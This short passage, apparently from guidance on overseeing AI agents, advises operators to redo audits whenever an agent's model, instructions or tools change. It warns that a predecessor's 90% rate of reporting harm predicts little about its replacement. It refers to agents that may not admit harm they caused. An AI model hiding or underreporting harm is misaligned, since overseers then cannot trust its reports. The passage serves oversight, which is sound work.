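The operator should also repeat the audit whenever it changes the agent's model, instructions or tools. A 90% reporting rate for last year's agent is weak evidence of how often its replacement will admit harm. Until auditors have read enough of the new agent's runs to estimate its rate, the operator should give a lack of reports no more weight than it would for an untested agent.
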